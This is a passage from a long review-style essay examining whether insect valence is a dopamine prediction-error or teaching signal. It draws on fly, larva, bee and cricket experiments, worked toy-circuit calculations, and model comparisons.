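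1. The fly smells an odour. Its Kenyon cells fire and excite both output neurons.
2. The fly's prediction for the odour is approach activity minus avoidance activity. If several odours are on offer, the fly usually chooses the one with the highest prediction.
3. Sugar or shock arrives, and each dopamine neuron adds up its inputs:

reward neuron = sugar + avoidance activity + k

punishment neuron = shock + approach activity + k

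4. Dopamine changes the synapses of the Kenyon cells that fired. The reward neuron acts on the synapses for avoidance and the punishment neuron on those for approach. Activity above a baseline weakens the synapses, and activity below it strengthens them.

Here k is a steady input that the dopamine neurons get directly from Kenyon cells. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

reward neuron − punishment neuron = (sugar − shock) − (approach − avoidance) = outcome − prediction

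The output neuron for avoidance excites the reward neuron. As the fly learns that an odour is good, its avoidance output falls, so the reward neuron receives less excitation and responds less to the same sugar.

Suppose both output neurons start at 2, k is 1, the baseline is 3 and the sugar is worth 1. On each trial, an output neuron's activity changes by half the gap between the baseline and its dopamine neuron's activity. Approach activity stays at 2 throughout.

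| Trial | Avoidance activity | Prediction | Reward neuron | Punishment neuron | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sugar | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2, sugar | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3, sugar | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 4, no sugar | 1.125 | 0.875 | 2.125 | 3 | −0.875 |

The last column has exactly the errors that the Rescorla-Wagner rule gave for the bee.

The reward neuron seems to signal the error by itself in this table only because the fly was trained with sugar alone, which makes the error equal to the distance of that neuron's activity from 3. If an untrained fly gets sugar and an equally strong shock together, both dopamine neurons go to 4 and the difference is 0. The reward neuron is as active as it was on trial 1, when the error was 1, because it receives no information about the shock. The punishment neuron likewise receives none about the sugar.

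No neuron in this version contains the error, and no synapse responds to it. The error still matters to the fly, because the prediction changes on each trial by half of the difference. Similarly, the rope in a tug-of war moves according to a net force that neither team exerts. A defender of the signed-error version can say that valence belongs to the whole circuit in this way. But then a fly that gets sugar and shock together is in the same neutral state as a fly to which nothing is happening, even though both its dopamine neurons are firing hard and it is storing a good memory and a bad one, which its brain seems to keep separate.

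The simple version also can't learn a prediction larger than the baseline minus k, which is 2 here. If the sugar is worth 3, avoidance activity falls to 0 and the reward neuron stays at 4 however often the sugar comes. The fly therefore can't learn to tell sugar worth 3 from sugar worth 4. On the signed-error version of valence, modest pleasures would fade as the fly came to expect them, but large ones would never fade completely.

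Bennett and colleagues remove the ceiling in a second version, in which each dopamine neuron gets both kinds of news:

reward neuron = k + (outcome − prediction)

punishment neuron = k − (outcome − prediction)

With k at 1, unexpected sugar gives 2 in the reward neurons and 0 in the punishment neurons, and the omission of fully expected sugar gives 0 and 2. Each neuron now carries the whole error, as the signed-error version requires. This arrangement needs extra wiring. Sugar has to inhibit punishment neurons, shock has to inhibit reward neurons, and output neurons need an additional inhibitory route to the dopamine neurons. Synapses also have to respond to both kinds of dopamine neuron, whereas in most experiments in adult flies they respond to only one. There is some evidence in larvae that dopamine neurons receive these mixed inputs.

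The modellers compared both versions with 439 behavioural experiments from 14 earlier studies, many of which had silenced or activated particular neurons. The correlation between the simulated and real effects was 0.68 for the simple version and 0.65 for the mixed one. We therefore can't determine from behaviour of this kind whether single neurons carry the error.

### Feedback in the larva

Both versions need connections that run back from output neurons to dopamine neurons. Eschbach, Fushiki and colleagues mapped the circuits that lead to all the dopamine neurons of the larva's mushroom body, synapse by synapse (*Recurrent architecture for adaptive regulation of learning in the insect brain*, 2020). They found a large population of neurons that carry feedback from the output neurons and link the systems for good and bad memories. According to Webb's account of their data, this feedback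 can make up more than half of a dopamine neuron's input.

*The connectome of an insect brain*, a later map of the entire larval brain, follows the signals from each neuron through up to five connections and measures what share of the neurons they reach send signals back. The share is 57% for dopamine neurons, among the highest in the brain, and 0.1% for Kenyon cells.

Jürgensen, Sakagiannis and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error drives associative learning and conditioned behavior in a spiking model*, tested this kind of feedback in a simulated larva with 72 Kenyon cells. With feedback, preference for a rewarded odour levelled off once the larva had learned to predict the reward, and a stronger reward produced a higher plateau. Without feedback, the preference rose quickly to its maximum and stopped only because the avoidance neuron had gone silent.

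This makes it plausible that larvae compute errors, but feedback can have other uses. *Selective consolidation of learning and memory via recall-gated plasticity* describes an output neuron in adult flies that inhibits a dopamine neuron in a different compartment, where long-term memories are stored. When the fly learns about a shock, the output neuron responds less, which leaves the dopamine neuron freer to fire and allows long-term learning to begin. The teaching signal in this circuit therefore grows as the fly learns, while an error signal would shrink. A wiring diagram can't be used to distinguish these two kinds of signal if it doesn't show whether connections excite or inhibit.

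### When the expected shock doesn't come

When an animal repeatedly meets a cue without the punishment that used to follow, it gradually stops avoiding the cue. Psychologists call this extinction. The predicted outcome was −1 and the actual outcome is 0, so the prediction error is 0 − (−1) = +1. The missing punishment should therefore act like a reward.

Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction*, tested this in flies. They paired an odour with 90-volt shocks, waited 30 minutes, let the flies smell the odour again without shock, and tested them half an hour later. Two exposures 15 minutes apart weakened the flies' avoidance of the odour, as did five exposures a minute apart, but two exposures a minute apart did not. Blocking the output of the PAM reward neurons only during the unshocked exposures prevented extinction.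 Blocking the PPL1 neurons that the flies had needed to learn about the shock made no difference. The same laboratory had found in 2017 that, conversely, flies need PPL1 neurons to extinguish a memory of sugar.

Extinction left the old memory in place. After training, the γ1pedc output neuron, which promotes approach, responded less to the shocked odour, and it still did so after extinction. Extinction weakened the odour response of M6, one of the avoidance neurons in the M4/6 group, as training with sugar might. The fly had stored a good memory alongside the bad one, much as the toy fly did after two shocks and then two sugars.

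*A Mechanistic Model for Reward Prediction and Extinction Learning* shows how the wiring could produce this. In the model, the γ1pedc neuron inhibits M6 less after shock training, so M6 responds more strongly to the odour and excites reward dopamine neurons, whose dopamine weakens the odour's synapses onto M6. Felsenberg and colleagues confirmed one of these steps by activating M4/6 neurons with light, which excited the dopamine neurons of the γ5 compartment. They also found that blocking M4/6 during the unshocked exposures reduced extinction. This result is hard to interpret, because blocking the same neurons while the flies smelled the other, harmless odour unexpectedly abolished their avoidance of the shocked one.

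In this chain, the odour that predicts shock excites the reward neurons by itself. When a shock does come, it presumably excites the punishment neurons enough to outweigh the reward neurons. The circuit can thus respond to a missing shock as it would under an error rule, without any neuron that represents the omission.

Felsenberg and colleagues inferred the role of the PAM neurons mostly by blocking them. McCurdy, Sareen and colleagues (2021) instead recorded from dopamine neurons in *Dopaminergic mechanism underlying reward-encoding of punishment omission during reversal learning in Drosophila*. Each fly, with its head held still, smelled two odours in turn and got a shock with one of them. After five rounds, they paired the shock with the other odour for two rounds. The team screened 17 types of dopamine neuron, with 7 to 11 flies for each.

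Only one type, PAM-β′2a, changed its response to the first odour when the shock no longer came with it. Its response had fallen over three rounds of training and rose again after a single round without shock. Responses did not change in flies that smelled the odours but never got shocks. Activating PAM-β′2a with light while flies smelled an odour made them avoid the odour less, and silencing it made them avoid the odour more. Silencing these neurons while the odour previously paired with shock came without it made flies worse at learning that the odour was now safe.

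This is good evidence that a missing punishment can work as a reward. It's less clear that PAM-β′2a signals an error. A positive error should raise a neuron's response above its usual level, but this response to the odour only rose from the low it had reached during training and never exceeded its starting level. A neuron that tracked how good the odour currently is would behave the same way, falling as the odour became dangerous and recovering as it became safe. McCurdy and colleagues answer that the effect of these neurons seems to be graded, so that even a partial recovery is more rewarding than none. That may be right, but it makes the signal a reward relative to recent experience.

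Other recordings have the same ambiguity. *Dopamine-mediated interactions between short- and long-term memory dynamics* reports, from electrical recordings in more than 500 flies, that PPL1 neurons responded to punishments, rewards and odours. Their activity could rise or fall with the value of each, whether innate or learned. This fits the mixed version of Bennett's model better than the simple one, because punishment neurons evidently receive reward signals too. But a neuron can signal an odour's learned value without subtracting it from the outcome, as an error signal requires.

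A dip in dopamine neuron activity can also be a signal. *Suppression of Dopamine Neurons Mediates Reward* reported that activating the PAM neurons of the γ3 compartment taught flies to avoid an odour, whereas activating most PAM neurons teaches attraction. Suppressing the γ3 neurons acted as a reward. At least some fly synapses can therefore use both increases and decreases in dopamine neuron activity, as they would need to if a single neuron signalled a signed error.

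### Choosing in proportion to reward

Some evidence that insect dopamine neurons signal errors comes from the choices flies make. Many animals choosing between two options divide their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards each has given, a pattern called the matching law. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, put single flies in a Y-shaped arena with a different odour in each of two arms. When a fly reached the end of an arm that had a reward waiting, half a second of red light activated its sugar-sensing neurons. This let the experimenters reward a fly hundreds of times without filling it up. The chance that a reward would become available differed between the odours and changed after every 80 trials.

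The 18 flies came close to matching. Their choices depended on rewards over several past trials, typically about seven, and not just on the latest one.

A mathematical result by Loewenstein and Seung connects matching to a family of learning rules. One member is

change in synapse ∝ odour activity × (reward − expected reward)

in which expected reward is a running average of recent rewards. Without this subtraction, rewards can only push a synapse in one direction. The synapses for both odours end up near their limit and the animal chooses between them about equally, however much better one of them is. The toy fly from the previous section would have this problem.

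The crucial experiment switched PAM neurons on directly. If these neurons normally signal reward minus expected reward, direct activation bypasses the subtraction and delivers the same signal every time, whatever the fly expects. Matching should then break down, and it largely did. When one odour had an 80% chance of reward and the other 20%, flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons learned to prefer the better odour, but flies rewarded through PAM neurons showed no significant preference. When the chances were 100% and 0%, the PAM flies did learn, but their preference levelled off at around 75%, as the rule without expectations predicts. Weak stimulation probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two methods taught flies about equally well in a different arena.

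Rajagopalan and colleagues have the best behavioural evidence that flies subtract an expectation somewhere between tasting sugar and releasing dopamine. But they didn't record from the dopamine neurons during the task, and a rule without expectations fitted some individual flies better. The expectation can also be a single average of recent rewards, whereas in the bee example each odour had its own prediction. That is closer to the baseline in Schroeder's early account of pleasure than to the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

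Carruthers puts valence before the error, and the experiment also suggests that in a fly he should look for valence upstream of the PAM neurons. If the subtraction takes place between the sugar-sensing neurons and the PAM neurons, something upstream of the PAM neurons still represents the sugar at full value.

### Blocking in bees, flies and crickets

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, an animal that has already learned that an odour predicts sugar learns nothing about a light later presented with that odour. This effect is called blocking, and it is the traditional test for learning from errors. The results in insects are mixed. Webb's survey cites an early report of blocking between odours in honeybees, but later work with careful controls did not clearly reproduce it. The survey also cites an attempt with odours in flies that found no blocking.

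Bennett and colleagues explain why such failures may be weak evidence against error signals. The Rescorla-Wagner rule assumes that the brain represents a mixture of two odours as the sum of the two. In a real mushroom body, some Kenyon cells fire only to the mixture, and others that respond to a single odour fall silent. The mixture therefore evokes only part of the prediction the fly learned for the first odour, so an error remains and the second odour gains value. In their simulations, blocking was strongest when the mixture preserved the first odour's pattern of Kenyon cell activity, weakened as that pattern changed, and vanished when it changed completely, even though the model learned from errors throughout.

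The argument is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test, because neither result with a pair of odours would count strongly against it. A better test uses two senses, since an odour and a visual pattern are less likely to interfere with each other. Locusts and crickets tested this way both show strong blocking.

Terao and Mizunami (2017), in *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning*, gave thirsty crickets strong salt water, which they dislike. One group received salt water paired eight times with a visual pattern, then twice with the pattern and an odour together, and did not learn to dislike the odour. A control group, which at first received the same number of patterns and salt drinks but at separate times, did learn to dislike it. An odour could also block learning about a pattern.

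Blocking has rival explanations, such as the two cues competing for the cricket's attention, so Terao and Mizunami looked for blocking with only one cue. They injected crickets with flupentixol, which blocks dopamine receptors, and paired an odour with salt water six times. The next day, when the drug had worn off, they gave two more pairings, which are normally enough for a cricket to learn, but these crickets didn't. Other crickets that had received the drug, but with the odour and salt water presented at separate times, learned normally the next day. So the drug had no lasting effect on learning, and the first group hadn't merely got used to the odour.

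In Terao and Mizunami's explanation, the drug stops dopamine from changing behaviour but does not stop the cricket from forming a prediction. The next day the odour already predicts salt water, so the dopamine neurons respond weakly and the cricket does not learn. Competition between cues seems unlikely to explain this, because there was only one cue. However, the explanation depends on the prediction forming at synapses that the drug does not affect, which nobody has observed, and the team did not record from dopamine neurons. Octopamine seems to play the same role when crickets learn about water as a reward, so crickets may signal errors about punishment with dopamine and errors about reward with octopamine.

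The later review *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect* uses errors to explain only part of cricket learning. In its model, errors govern one of the three types of synapse that change during learning. The other two store the prediction and change whenever the cue and the outcome occur together.

### Recordings of errors

For years the closest thing to a direct test in flies was an experiment by Dylla, Raiser and colleagues (2017), in *Trace Conditioning in Drosophila Induces Associative Plasticity in Mushroom Body Kenyon Cells*. They recorded from dopamine neurons while flies learned that a shock would follow an odour after a gap. In most compartments the neurons came to respond more strongly to the odour than in untrained flies, which is one sign of an error signal. Their responses to the shock also shrank over the trials, but about as much as in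 flies that received the odour and shock 90 seconds apart. Dylla and colleagues concluded that the neurons were not signalling errors. Bennett and colleagues reply that 90 seconds may not have been long enough to make the two events unrelated for the fly, and they consider the evidence insufficient either way.

Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that timing explains some of the disagreement. Feedback from output neurons is available only while the fly is smelling the odour, so dopamine neurons would have no expectation to subtract in experiments where the shock comes after the odour has gone. They might have one in experiments where the shock and odour overlap.

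The clearest recordings so far are from another part of the brain. Choi, Srinivasan and Grover (2026), in *Multi-timescale learning signals in Drosophila dopaminergic neurons*, followed the PPM3 dopamine neurons trial by trial while flies learned that a cue predicted something unpleasant. The neurons' response moved from the unpleasant event to the cue. Their activity fell when the event failed to come and rose when it was stronger than expected. When the experimenters put a gap between the cue and the event, both these responses and the learned behaviour took more trials to appear, and the neurons became active in the gap around the time the event was due. The neurons also changed more slowly over many trials, in step with how well the fly had learned.

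So at least one type of fly dopamine neuron, PPM3, shows the hallmarks of prediction error, with a large signal meaning that things are worse than expected. But PPM3 neurons don't belong to PAM or PPL1, the clusters that drive learning in the mushroom body. They send their fibres mainly to the central complex, a region in the middle of the brain involved in orientation and walking. The recordings therefore don't show that PAM or PPL1 neurons carry errors when they change the synapses that store odour memories. PPM3 neurons might receive an error that the mushroom body has computed, or they might be part of a separate system that computes its own. Their activity during the gap suggests a source other than the feedback that Rajagopalan and colleagues describe, because that feedback stops when the cue does.

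This is the most favorable insect result for the signed-error version of the theory, but it is also an awkward one. If valence is a prediction error, PPM3 is the strongest candidate for a neuron that carries it. However, most of the experiments that link dopamine to learned approach and avoidance in flies concern PAM and PPL1. Until someone manipulates PPM3 during learning in the same way, it is unclear what its error signals do for the fly.

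### Learning without an error signal

Webb thinks prediction error has too much influence on the field. The theory is attractive because it explains a lot of animal behaviour, has support from studies of mammals, and is central to machine learning. But she worries that researchers who look for errors in the mushroom body will interpret any feedback as the subtraction the theory predicts, and will overlook whatever else the circuit does. Two models show what they might miss.

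In *Models of heterogeneous dopamine signaling in an insect learning and memory center*, Jiang and Litwin-Kumar (2021) built networks without specifying in advance what the dopamine neurons would signal. The networks had 200 Kenyon cells, 20 output neurons, 20 dopamine neurons and 60 feedback neurons. A computer adjusted the connections among all but the Kenyon cells until the network could learn new associations using only dopamine-dependent changes in the Kenyon cells' synapses. This adjustment represents evolution and development, and the later learning represents what one fly learns during its life.

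The dopamine neurons in the trained networks responded to different things, some to rewards or punishments and others to what an odour predicted. Prediction error appeared as a pattern across the whole population rather than in each neuron. The networks needed feedback for extinction and for second-order learning, in which an odour gains value because it predicts another odour that predicts a reward, but not for simple learning about an odour and a reward. In networks trained to detect novelty instead, other patterns of dopamine activity dominated.

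The signed-error version could still accept an error as valence if it is spread over 20 neurons. But the same neurons also carry several other patterns, including those for novelty and for reward itself. Someone who says that valence is the error pattern needs a reason for choosing it over the others. Dopamine's role in learning can't be that reason, because all the patterns affect what the synapses learn.

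Gkanias, McCurdy and colleagues (2022), in *An incentive circuit for memory dynamics in the mushroom body*, go further and propose a rule with no prediction error in it. (Webb is one of the authors.) The rule is

change in synapse = D × (Kenyon cell activity + strength − resting strength)

where D is the effect of dopamine, which can be negative or positive. Suppose D is −0.5 at each shock, Kenyon cell activity is 1, and the synapse starts at its resting strength of 1.

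- Shock 1: the change is −0.5 × (1 + 1 − 1) = −0.5, so the strength falls to 0.5.
- Shock 2: the change is −0.5 × (1 + 0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so it falls to 0.25.
- Shock 3: the change is −0.5 × (1 + 0.25 − 1) = −0.125, so it falls to 0.125.

The synapse has lost 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875 of its strength, which matches the bee's predictions under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. The learning curves are identical even though D was the same at every shock, so a curve that levels off is no evidence that dopamine signals errors. The two rules would give different results in other experiments. Under the synaptic rule, a cue with its own Kenyon cells would not be blocked by another cue unless feedback changed the dopamine, and a weak shock would eventually weaken the synapse as much as a strong one.

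Gkanias and colleagues put the rule into a circuit of six dopamine neurons and six output neurons, based on identified cells. The circuit reproduces learning, extinction and the transfer of memories into long-term storage. It lacks the direct negative feedback loop that a prediction error would need. When the team simulated 92 experimental interventions, following Bennett and colleagues, the correlation with real flies was 0.76, slightly higher than for either error model. The difference is too small to establish which model is better, particularly when the models have different numbers of parts, but the result shows that a circuit can reproduce fly behavior without being built around prediction errors.

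The γ1pedc compartment is where the two approaches conflict most directly. In Bennett's simple model, an output neuron that promotes approach excites the punishment neuron, so the punishment signal fades as the fly learns. In real flies, the γ1pedc output neuron *inhibits* its own punishment neuron. As shocks weaken the output neuron's response to an odour, this inhibition lifts, and the punishment neuron can respond more strongly the next time. The recordings by McCurdy and colleagues fit this, since the response of the γ1pedc dopamine neuron to the shocked odour grew during training. (An error signal that had moved to the cue would also grow, so the recording doesn't settle the matter alone.)

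The compartment that gave the clearest example of the gated rule is thus one of the least likely places to find an error that shrinks with training. The two simplest error-based accounts of valence also differ on what an ordinary training session there would be like for the fly. If valence is the teaching signal, and the inhibition works as Gkanias and colleagues suppose, the fifth pairing of odour and shock could be worse for the fly than the first. If valence is outcome minus prediction, the fifth should be less bad, because the fly has come to expect the shock.

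## Does a fly seek the dopamine signals that teach it attraction?

PAM neurons teach attraction, so on the simplest error-based account, valence = M, a fly is in a good state whenever they fire, even if there is no sugar. If they fire in only one part of a chamber, the fly should prefer that part.

Researchers can offer flies this choice with light. They breed flies with two added genes. One, the driver, selects the neurons, and the other gives those neurons a channel that opens in red light and makes them fire. Flies with only one of the two genes get the same light without the extra firing, so they serve as controls. The usual driver for the whole PAM cluster is R58E02.

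### Attraction later, aversion now

Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, expected PAM activity to make flies eat more. They first confirmed that it teaches attraction. Groups of 20–25 hungry flies smelled an odour for a minute while pulses of red light, at 30 microwatts per square millimetre (μW/mm²), switched on their PAM neurons. The flies then smelled a second odour without the light. Given a choice between the two, the eight groups strongly preferred the odour paired with the light.

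In the feeding test, a single hungry fly had an hour with two identical patches of sugar. Whenever it touched one of them, a red light came on for 1.5 seconds, which made its PAM neurons fire more than sugar alone would. At 13.5 μW/mm², flies fed much less from the patch that triggered the light (49–60 flies per group). They started fewer feeding bouts, though each bout lasted about as long as usual. The result was the same with sugar a tenth as strong, in flies that had gone two days without food, and in males. At 3.8 μW/mm², the light had no significant effect.

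The flies might have left the sugar only because the light made them run. So the researchers glued flies down on their backs and touched sugar to their mouthparts, five times without light and then five times with it. When the light activated their PAM neurons, the flies extended the proboscis less often (32–85 flies per group). Control flies did not show this drop, so neither the light itself nor the order of the trials caused it.

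In another test, red light filled two opposite quarters of a round arena for 30 seconds and then the other two. Eight groups of flies consistently avoided the lit quarters, at intensities from 4 to 35 μW/mm². When light filled the whole arena for five seconds, the flies walked faster and turned more. Activating bitter-sensing neurons produces a similar response, but it ends as soon as the light goes off, whereas the PAM flies' response continued. The aversion also appeared with a different genetic tool, with flickering light, and in flies that had just fed.

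The aversion overrode other attractions. When the researchers put the odour the flies had been trained to prefer in the same quarters as the light, the flies avoided those quarters about as much as they avoided light alone. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons together with the PAM neurons did not make the flies stay either.

Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues suggest that PAM neurons directly excite the output neurons for avoidance, which produces avoidance now, and also weaken the synapses from active Kenyon cells onto those output neurons, which produces attraction later. The toy brain with four Kenyon cells can do this if PAM neurons add 3 to the avoidance neuron while they are active.

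| Situation | Approach activity | Avoidance activity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odour A, untrained | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Odour A, untrained, PAM neurons on | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| Odour A after two pairings with PAM activity | 2 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Odour A after two pairings, PAM neurons on again | 2 | 3.4 | −1.4 |

In the toy model, the fly runs from the event that teaches it to like the odour. The model isn't quite right, because it predicts that training will roughly halve the aversion to the light, but training made little difference in the real flies. Nobody recorded from the output neurons during these tests, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

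### Too little, too much, or the wrong neurons

Silencing the PAM neurons while flies fed also reduced feeding, though less than activating them did (117–123 flies per group). Normal PAM activity therefore seems to help flies eat. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues raise the possibility of an inverted U, in which moderate dopamine activity is best and too little or too much disrupts behaviour.

Light at 30 μW/mm² taught attraction very well, and that is more than twice the intensity that put flies off their food. So it wouldn't help a defender of valence = M to argue that ordinary PAM activity is good and the experimenters produced too much of it. Even if the amount was excessive, it was still an effective teaching signal, which is all the theory requires.

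Results for parts of the PAM cluster are different again. Activating the γ3 neurons alone teaches avoidance, but it had no significant effect on feeding. Four other drivers each cover some of the PAM neurons, and activating those neurons taught attraction in every case. Flies strongly preferred the light with one of these drivers, weakly preferred it with another, and showed no preference with the remaining two. Activating a further subset increased feeding somewhat, most clearly on weak sugar, but taught the flies nothing and had no significant effect on where they went.

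The aversion must come from some subset that the team didn't test, or from many subsets acting together. The flies that showed no preference matter at least as much for the theory, because their PAM neurons were sending a signal that could teach attraction, yet the flies neither sought nor avoided it. In the flies that ate more, by contrast, the neurons affected appetite without teaching anything.

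### A laboratory that found the opposite

Mohammad, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons that inform Drosophila olfactory memory have distinct, acute functions*, used the same R58E02 driver and found strong attraction. Their flies walked in narrow chambers, 55 millimetres long, with alternating bands of red light and darkness. The team scored each fly's preference from −1 to 1, as time in the light minus time in the dark, divided by total time. In one experiment, at 70 μW/mm², the flies scored 0.79 higher than controls.

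These flies were fed males, while Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues mostly used hungry females. Those differences probably don't explain the conflicting results, because the later team also saw aversion in fed flies and a drop in feeding in males. The chambers also had different shapes. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues say they can't explain the conflict.

The attraction that Mohammad and colleagues found is hard to interpret because it came mainly from changes in walking speed. A fly that wanders with no regard for the light, but walks half as fast in it, spends two thirds of its time in the light and one third in the dark. It scores 0.33 and appears to prefer the light without having chosen it. Slowing down may be how a fly stays where it likes to be, or it may only be an effect of dopamine on the legs. The same doubt applies to flies that sped up and left, but not to the flies that still refused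 sugar when glued down.

The team also found that silencing the Kenyon cells prevented the flies from learning about odours but left their attraction to the light intact. Reducing dopamine, by blocking the enzyme that makes it, cut the attraction by only about 46% on average. The researchers had to reduce two other transmitters as well, glutamate and octopamine, to remove almost all of the attraction. Some dopamine probably remained after the treatments, so it may account for more of the attraction than 46%.

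This is the best result so far for the view that PAM activity is a good state, but it gives little support to the claim that the state is good because it teaches. The flies still sought PAM activity when the Kenyon cells were silent, even though it no longer taught them about odours.

### Fifty lines of flies and four set-ups

A single test can mislead, so it helps to check whether flies seek activation of the same neurons in different situations. In the preprint *Pain is so close to pleasure*, Rohrsen, Kumpf and colleagues (2021) tested about 50 lines of flies in four set-ups. Most of the lines had the light-sensitive channel in a different set of dopamine neurons, and all the flies were genetically blind so that they would not react to seeing the light.

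- Red T-maze: a group of flies had a minute to choose between a dark arm and one with red light.
- Yellow T-maze: the choice was the same, but the light was yellow, which activates the channel more effectively.
- Y-maze: a single fly explored three arms for an hour, and red light came on whenever it entered one of them.
- Joystick: a tethered fly pushed a small platform sideways with its legs, which turned yellow light on or off.

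In every set-up, flies avoided the light if it activated their heat-sensing or bitter-sensing neurons. No line with the channel in dopamine neurons gave consistent results. Flies from one line approached the light in the red T-maze, avoided it in the Y-maze, and showed no preference with yellow light. The lines' scores in one set-up did not predict their scores in another.

Only 13 lines went through all four tests, and three of those had scores with the same sign each time. That is little more than expected by chance, since random signs would all match one time in eight, or in one or two lines out of 13. The researchers retested the two lines with the strongest scores. In the yellow T-maze, with about 1,000 flies per group, neither showed a preference. With the joystick, the line that had always approached the light now avoided it. The line that had always avoided the light did so at first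 but tended to turn it on by the end.

Both lines include PPM3 neurons, the type that has given the clearest recordings of prediction errors in flies. If those errors were bad states, one might expect the flies to turn the light off and keep it off. But the lines also include several other types of dopamine neuron, so the test is weak.

Rohrsen and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They tuned the light to suit the sensory neurons, and it may not have suited dopamine neurons. Their flies were well fed, whereas earlier studies had found rewarding effects of dopamine neurons in hungry or thirsty flies. Three of the four tests also had too few flies to detect small effects. Given these limits, some dopamine neurons may still have a consistent value for the fly. But the study counts against the common assumption that if a neuron can replace sugar or shock in training, the fly will also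 work to switch it on or off.

### Dopamine neurons with several effects

Fly larvae allow a simpler test, because a researcher can activate a single dopamine neuron on each side of the brain. In *Individual dopaminergic neurons induce unique, yet overlapping combinations of behavioural modulations*, Toshima, Behrad and colleagues (2026) studied three such neurons, d1, f1 and g1, which biologists associate with punishment. They activated one type of neuron either together with an odour or at a separate time, and later tested whether the larvae approached the odour.

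Activating any one of the three neurons alone taught larvae to approach an odour that came at a separate time, as though the odour now meant safety, but did not teach them to avoid an odour that came with the activation. Activating f1 and g1 together taught both the approach and the avoidance. Larvae trained with d1 or f1 acted on what they had learned only if the same neuron was active again during the test. This makes sense for an animal escaping a bad taste, because it has no reason to flee once the taste has gone. Activating d1 or g1 also made larvae slow down and bend their bodies, whereas f1 taught just as well but had no detectable effect on movement.

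A larva that stops and turns might be trying to get away or to stay where it is. To find out which, Toshima and colleagues let larvae choose between the dark and lit halves of a dish. Activating a large set of dopamine neurons that includes d1, f1 and g1 made larvae avoid the light more. Activating the larval reward neurons with R58E02 made larvae approach the light more than controls did, which is hard to reconcile with their faster, straighter movement.

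| Study using R58E02 | Animals | Movement | Place preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues | Adults | Faster, more turning | Avoided the light |
| Mohammad and colleagues | Adults | Slower | Preferred the light |
| Rohrsen and colleagues | Blind adults | Not compared for this driver | Avoided red light in the T-maze, but not consistently elsewhere |
| Toshima and colleagues | Larvae | Faster, less bending | Preferred the light, relative to controls |

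The larvae may be a special case, because R58E02 targets only three dopamine neurons on each side of the larval brain. Those neurons die during metamorphosis, and about 120 new ones replace them in the adult. But the table shows that speed doesn't reliably indicate what an animal prefers, since moving faster goes with approach in larvae and avoidance in adults.

Dopamine neurons are also active when flies move of their own accord. The review *Dopamine modulation of sensory processing and adaptive behavior in flies* describes recordings in which the dopamine neurons of several compartments, including β1, β2 and γ3 to γ5, were more active when flies walked. In *Context-dependent representations of movement in Drosophila dopaminergic reinforcement pathways*, Zolin, Cohn and colleagues (2021) recorded from the mushroom body's dopamine neurons while flies tracked an odour. In a University of Washington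 article about the work, Levinson reports that activity in some of the neurons predicted what the flies would do next.

So a PAM neuron can fire because the fly has found sugar or because it is walking. If its firing is a good state in both cases, then a fly has positive valence whenever it walks. This is a strange result for a theory that defines valence by how a creature evaluates outcomes, though it isn't absurd, since moving towards food may be good for a hungry animal. The alternative is to count the firing only when it changes a synapse, but then two identical bursts of dopamine could differ in valence because a few Kenyon cells were active during one of them.

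### Preferences without a mushroom body

Rohrsen and colleagues also point out that flies without mushroom bodies have no trouble expressing preferences. They can learn most tasks quite well, except those that involve odours. In the standard account of odour learning, PAM and PPL1 neurons change the synapses of Kenyon cells, which these flies lack.

Berg could dismiss the preferences, because a fixed tendency to leave a hot place is like a thermostat's response. The learning is harder to dismiss. Either these flies have valence without the mushroom body's teaching signals, or other teaching signals play the same role elsewhere in the brain. The second explanation is plausible, because flies have dopamine neurons that serve other regions. If it is right, PAM and PPL1 are at most one place where a fly's valence could be.

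In normal flies, too, the immediate attraction of sugar seems to bypass the mushroom body. Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues note that sugar acts through neurons in a lower part of the brain, near the mouthparts, to make flies stop and stay. They suggest that these circuits must usually override any aversion that PAM neurons cause, because flies would otherwise flee from their food.

### Can valence still be the teaching signal?

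These experiments all switch on a whole population of dopamine neurons at once, which nothing in nature does. Sugar excites different PAM neurons by different amounts and at different times, so an artificial burst might be unpleasant even if each natural one is pleasant. This is a good reason not to conclude that sugar-evoked PAM activity is bad for flies. It is a weaker defence of valence = M, because the artificial burst teaches attraction as a natural reward does. If the artificial burst is a bad state, something other than its power to teach makes it bad.

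Another defence is that valence might belong to only some of the PAM neurons. The best candidates are those of the β1 and β2 compartments. Activating them teaches attraction, and both Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues and Mohammad and colleagues found that flies strongly prefer to have them on. Mohammad and colleagues also found that flies avoid places where light silences these neurons, so their ordinary activity seems to matter to the fly. (They are also among the neurons that are active during walking, so silencing them may simply change how flies move.)

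A theory limited to the β neurons would fit the evidence better, but it would be a different theory. Other PAM neurons also teach attraction, yet flies are indifferent to their activation. Flies do seek activation of the β neurons, so the theory would depend on immediate preference to determine which teaching signals count as valence. Reducing dopamine cut this preference by about two thirds, and reducing glutamate also weakened it, so even the preference for β activation doesn't depend on dopamine alone.

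The reply closest to Berg's own view is to deny that valence has to show in what an animal does now. What matters is the effect on later behaviour, and by that standard the PAM signal does very well. Jovanoski, Duquenoy and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic systems create reward seeking despite adverse consequences*, paired odours with the activation of a subset of reward neurons, and flies afterwards neglected food and endured electric shocks to reach those odours. The University of Oxford's *Flies neglect food and endure shocks to seek a dopamine reward* describes this as seeking a reward greater than the sum of natural ones. But what the flies pursued was the odour. The experiment doesn't show that they would have stayed with the activation itself, and a signal can create a powerful goal without being pleasant. (Dopamine may also have more to do with wanting a reward than with liking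 it.)

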